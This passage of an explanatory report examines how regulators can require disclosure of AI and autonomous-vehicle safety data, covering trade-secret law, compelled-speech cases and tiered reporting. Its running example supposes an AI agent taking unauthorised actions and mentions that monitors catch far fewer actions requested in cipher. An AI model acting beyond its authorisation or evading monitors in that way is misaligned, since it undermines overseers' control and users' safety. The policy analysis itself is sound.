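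The case was about a muscular dystrophy drug that the FDA had given accelerated approval against the unanimous recommendation of its reviewers. The agency released about 45,000 pages with some redactions, and the court let the redactions stand because publishing the redacted material would foreseeably have harmed the manufacturer. The internal dispute gave the public a strong reason to want the data, but the test is whether disclosure would harm the company, regardless of what readers would learn.

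FOIA applies only to federal agencies. States have their own rules. For example, Utah protects companies' applications, and the state AI laws exempt incident reports from disclosure.

### Does an incident rate have to stay secret?

Suppose a developer's AI agent runs 50 million sessions in a quarter. Monitors confirm 120 unauthorised actions, and tests suggest that they catch 60% of such actions. The true total is therefore about 200, or 4.0 per million sessions. The argument for keeping that rate secret has four premises:

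1. The rate would tell outsiders something they don't already know.
2. They could use it to cause harm.
3. The harm would outweigh the benefit of publication.
4. No less revealing version of the figure would provide the same benefit.

The first premise is true of the rate but may not be true of the number of sessions, because companies often advertise how many people use their products.

The second premise, that disclosure would help rivals or attackers, is much weaker. A rival can't rebuild the agent from the number 4.0, and an attacker learns that the agent sometimes misbehaves but not how to make it do so. More detailed figures could be dangerous. If the report revealed that monitors caught only 20% of actions that users requested in cipher, attackers would know which method to try.

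A rival could also use the rate in its advertising, and the developer might lose customers. That is a commercial harm, but it comes from buyers learning that the product is less safe. Charnock and colleagues accept that high-level summaries cannot remove all risk to a developer's reputation. That risk alone should not justify secrecy, because the companies with the worst records would then have the strongest claim to it.

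Whether the harm outweighs the benefit depends on how much detail is published. Publication would let customers compare products and let researchers look for errors, as Trujillo and colleagues did with platforms' moderation figures. Neither group needs the wording of a successful attack. A regulator can publish the overall rate and withhold the breakdown by method, so the fourth premise is usually false too.

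A more serious objection is that publication may discourage companies from looking for problems. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A reporting condition can reduce that danger by specifying which tests the company must run and how. That doesn't work for tests a company devises itself, so a regulator may learn more if it lets companies report those results privately at first. Kolt and colleagues also suggest legal protection for developers that report in good faith, because a safety report can become evidence in a lawsuit.

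### What driverless-car companies kept secret

In January 2022 Waymo sued the California DMV to keep parts of its permit application secret. Someone had requested the application under the state's public records law, received a copy with the passages Waymo objected to blacked out, and challenged the redactions. The disputed passages covered how the cars handled certain conditions, when control returned to a human, and how the company dealt with collisions. Waymo argued that disclosure would help its competitors and discourage investment. The following month a court in Sacramento granted a preliminary injunction that kept the passages secret.

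Waymo's concern was reasonable for engineering details that rivals could copy, but weaker for the company's handling of collisions, which matters to anyone who shares the road with its cars. Because the passages stayed secret, the case provides no evidence on whether publication would have caused the harm Waymo predicted.

The California Public Utilities Commission had presumed since 2013 that ride-hailing companies' annual reports were confidential, but it dropped the presumption in March 2020. Uber and Lyft then argued that their trip data were trade secrets. That December an administrative law judge largely rejected the argument but let the companies withhold exact trip coordinates, which could identify passengers. The commission's general rules require a robotaxi company to give a legal ground for anything it wants to withhold from its quarterly reports.

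The judge had good reason to treat passengers' privacy separately. In 2014 New York City released records of about 173 million taxi trips with the licence numbers disguised. A programmer quickly recovered the numbers, and a researcher matched some trips to photographs of celebrities getting into cabs. This is much firmer evidence of harm than companies have offered for most of their claims about competition.

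NHTSA's crash reporting order lets companies claim confidentiality for the driving software version, the written description of the crash, and whether the car was in conditions it was designed for. NHTSA publishes the rest. The June 2025 amendment changed which crashes companies must report but still allows these claims.

Waymo has left its crash descriptions public, while Tesla has asked NHTSA to withhold its own. When *The Washington Post* sued for withheld crash data, Tesla argued in 2025 that competitors could use the data to assess how well each version of its software and hardware performed. That may be true, but buyers and safety researchers want to make the same assessment, and publishing a version number doesn't reveal how the software works.

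Secrecy also hindered research. Teoh and colleagues had to read crash descriptions to make their comparison, which is impossible when the description field is blank. Regulators can still get the information, as California's DMV now does.

There is little public evidence that rivals have gained from the crash descriptions or mileage Waymo publishes. But Waymo has a good safety record and benefits from the publicity, so its experience is weak evidence of how publication would affect a company with a bad record.

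### What a government can compel a company to publish

Even when a figure isn't secret, the First Amendment limits the power of American governments to make a company publish it. Courts use three main tests:

- A government can require a business to publish purely factual and uncontroversial information about its products or services if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome. This test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985).
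- Other rules on commercial speech usually face *intermediate scrutiny*. The government needs a substantial interest, and the rule must directly advance it without restricting or compelling much more speech than necessary.
- Rules that compel other kinds of speech usually face *strict scrutiny*, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. Few laws survive it.

A 2022 California law required large platforms to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and on how they moderated posts in each category. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that the law probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects, applied strict scrutiny, and ruled for the social media company X. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce those requirements.

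The invalidated parts included statistics on how many posts each platform had flagged in the disputed categories, so a metric is not neutral just because it is numerical. A company must decide what is false and harmful before it can count "misinformation", but it can count crashes in which an airbag went off just by inspecting the cars.

California's climate disclosure laws raise the same issue. In January 2026, Ninth Circuit judges explored the line between standardised factual data and narratives that depend on a company's judgement, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*. Akin Gump's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261?* explains that the court has kept two requirements blocked because they are probably unconstitutional, though it has not made a final ruling on them. These are the law on reporting climate-related financial risk and the emissions law's duty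 to report *Scope 3* emissions, which come from a company's suppliers and customers and which the company often has to estimate. The first reports under the rest of the emissions law were due on November 10, 2026.

#### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The most important pending case for AI concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI also argued that the law was too vague and unlawfully compelled it to speak.

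In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block California's AI training data transparency law while xAI's lawsuit against it continued. The judge accepted that training data could in principle be a trade secret but found that xAI had not shown its datasets to be uniquely sensitive compared with competitors' data, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*. Anthropic and OpenAI comply with the law, according to *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit* in Mother Jones, whose publisher filed the brief opposing the lawsuit. Their compliance suggests that publishing a summary of training data need not ruin a developer, although each company chooses how much detail to give.

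The judge also distinguished reporting to a government from disclosing directly to the public. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that, under a 2025 Ninth Circuit ruling on drug prices, direct public disclosure generally faces strict scrutiny unless it counts as commercial speech. The judge applied intermediate scrutiny to AB 2013. California wants the appeals court to apply a more lenient test, while xAI wants strict scrutiny.

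At the appeals court hearing on November 18, 2026, the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They cited recent rulings upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

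Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Those laws require developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk, which depends heavily on judgement. A requirement to report unauthorised actions per million sessions, under a fixed definition, should be easier to defend because the count concerns the company's own product and leaves little to judgement.

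Regulators can also strengthen their legal position by having companies report to them and then publishing selected figures. This doesn't remove the legal risk, because the law in the X case also required companies to report to the attorney general. Attaching an unconstitutional demand to a permit doesn't by itself make it constitutional, either. But a regulator can more easily justify requiring a robotaxi company to report its crash rate as a condition of driving on public roads than requiring it to report its opinions.

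### What each way of limiting disclosure costs

Tiered disclosure gives different audiences different levels of detail. Kolt and colleagues would send information on a model's design and training only to governments. They would send information on risks, incidents and safeguards to governments, independent experts and other developers that contribute their own. An incident report would describe what the model did without revealing its architecture. Other developers could receive a version without the company's name, though the details might still identify the company.

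The drawback is that the public has to trust people who have seen more information than it has. Each recipient is also another place the information could be stolen from, so Kolt and colleagues want governments to have strong information security and the expertise to use what they receive. A regulator can reduce the risk by collecting only the data it needs.

Some descriptions of safety measures don't belong in the restricted tier. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between training that shapes how a model behaves and safeguards that catch particular violations. A general description of the training seldom helps an attacker, but a filter's settings might.

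**Publishing rates instead of volumes** hides the size of a company's business, but also how much evidence supports the rate. The example developer had 120 confirmed incidents in 50 million sessions. A smaller developer with 12 in 5 million and the same detection rate would report the same adjusted rate of 4.0 per million. If the detection rate is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval is about 3.3 to 4.8 for the large developer and 2.1 to 7.0 for the small one.

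Publishing the interval solves that problem but can give away the volume. For a reasonably large count n, the half-width of the interval is about

half-width = 1.96 × rate / √n

If a developer publishes a rate of 4.0 incidents per million sessions, with a confidence interval of about ±0.72, a rival can work out that the developer detected roughly 120 incidents. If the developer also publishes its 60% detection rate, the rival can estimate 200 incidents in all and therefore 50 million sessions. If the developer rounded the interval outward to "3 to 5", the rival would instead estimate about 26 million sessions.

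**An index against a baseline quarter** hides the rate itself:

index = 100 × current rate / baseline rate

If the developer's rate was 5.0 in the baseline quarter, its index is now 80. A company whose rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4 also has an index of 80, although its product is ten times as safe by this measure. An index shows a trend but is useless for comparing companies. It suits computing power better than harm, and Charnock and colleagues suggest normalised summaries for reporting computing power. The regulator should choose the baseline quarter, since a company would prefer to start from a bad one.

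**Delay** works well when information loses its commercial value quickly. Charnock and colleagues propose giving regulators and auditors details of how internal models relate to public ones, then publishing them after a short wait. But developers release new models every few months, so a figure published six months late may describe a model that few people still use. For a security flaw, the delay should end when the company repairs it or after a fixed period such as 90 days, whichever comes first, so that the company can't keep the flaw secret by never repairing it.

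**Aggregation** combines figures across weeks, places or companies. A quarterly average of 4.0 could conceal twelve weeks at 3.0 and one at 16, so regulators should still see the weekly figures. An industry total protects individual companies' figures only if it covers enough companies. If it covers only two, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's.

**Differential privacy** protects individual users by adding random noise to a figure. For any possible result, it guarantees that

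P(result with one person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without that person's data)

and that the same holds with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy and requires more noise. If each person can change a count by at most one, noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε is enough. When ε is 0.5, the noise is within 6 of zero about 95% of the time. That barely affects a count of 120, but it makes a count of 3 in a small town useless.

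The protection also weakens with each release. Twelve monthly figures, each with an ε of 0.5, could add up to an ε of 6 for someone who appears in all of them. The published figures could then be up to about 400 times (e⁶) as likely with that person's data as without it. The noise also wouldn't hide the developer's 50 million sessions from a rival, because it is designed to conceal only one person's data.

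**Justified redactions** require a company to defend each deletion. In FOIA lawsuits, agencies often have to produce a *Vaughn index*, a list of what they have withheld and why. A regulator could ask companies for a similar list with every report, giving the ground for each redaction, the expected harm and the date the secrecy should end. The regulator would need staff to review the claims, and it could charge companies for clearly unfounded ones. The published part of the list would help readers judge how much evidence they were missing, for instance when a company redacts as much as Anthropic did from METR's assessment.

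### One report for three audiences

The example developer's quarterly report could combine several of these methods:

| Item | Regulator sees | Auditor sees | Public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 50 million | The logs behind the total | 25 to 100 million |
| Unauthorised actions | 120 confirmed, about 200 estimated | All 120 files and a random sample of other sessions | 4.0 per million, with an interval of 3 to 5 |
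| Trend | Weekly rates | The data for both quarters | Down 20% from the baseline quarter |
| Detection rate | 60% overall, 20% for requests in cipher | Planted test cases and their results | 60% overall |
| Flaw under repair | The method and a repair date | Steps to reproduce it | Its share of incidents now, and details after the repair or 90 days |
| People affected | Counts by region, without names | Identities where a check requires them | Shares for large regions |
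| Redactions | The full text and the company's reasons | The full text | The number, grounds and end dates |

The report need not include prices or plans for new data centres, because the regulator doesn't need them to judge whether the agent is safe. In its published statement, the auditor should explain which figures it recalculated and how many files it read, since the public cannot check the 4.0 itself.

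The regulator has to review the public column as a whole, because a rival could combine published figures to work out withheld ones. Suppose the flaw caused 15 of the 120 confirmed incidents. The public version can give the flaw's share as one-eighth. If it also gave the number 15, a rival could multiply by eight to get 120, then use the published rates to work out the number of sessions. If the developer already advertises its usage, there is no reason to give the number of sessions only as a range.

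Deaths and serious injuries need an exception. The regulator should disclose each one promptly, with enough detail for people to avoid the danger, even if a rival could use the count to estimate the developer's volume.
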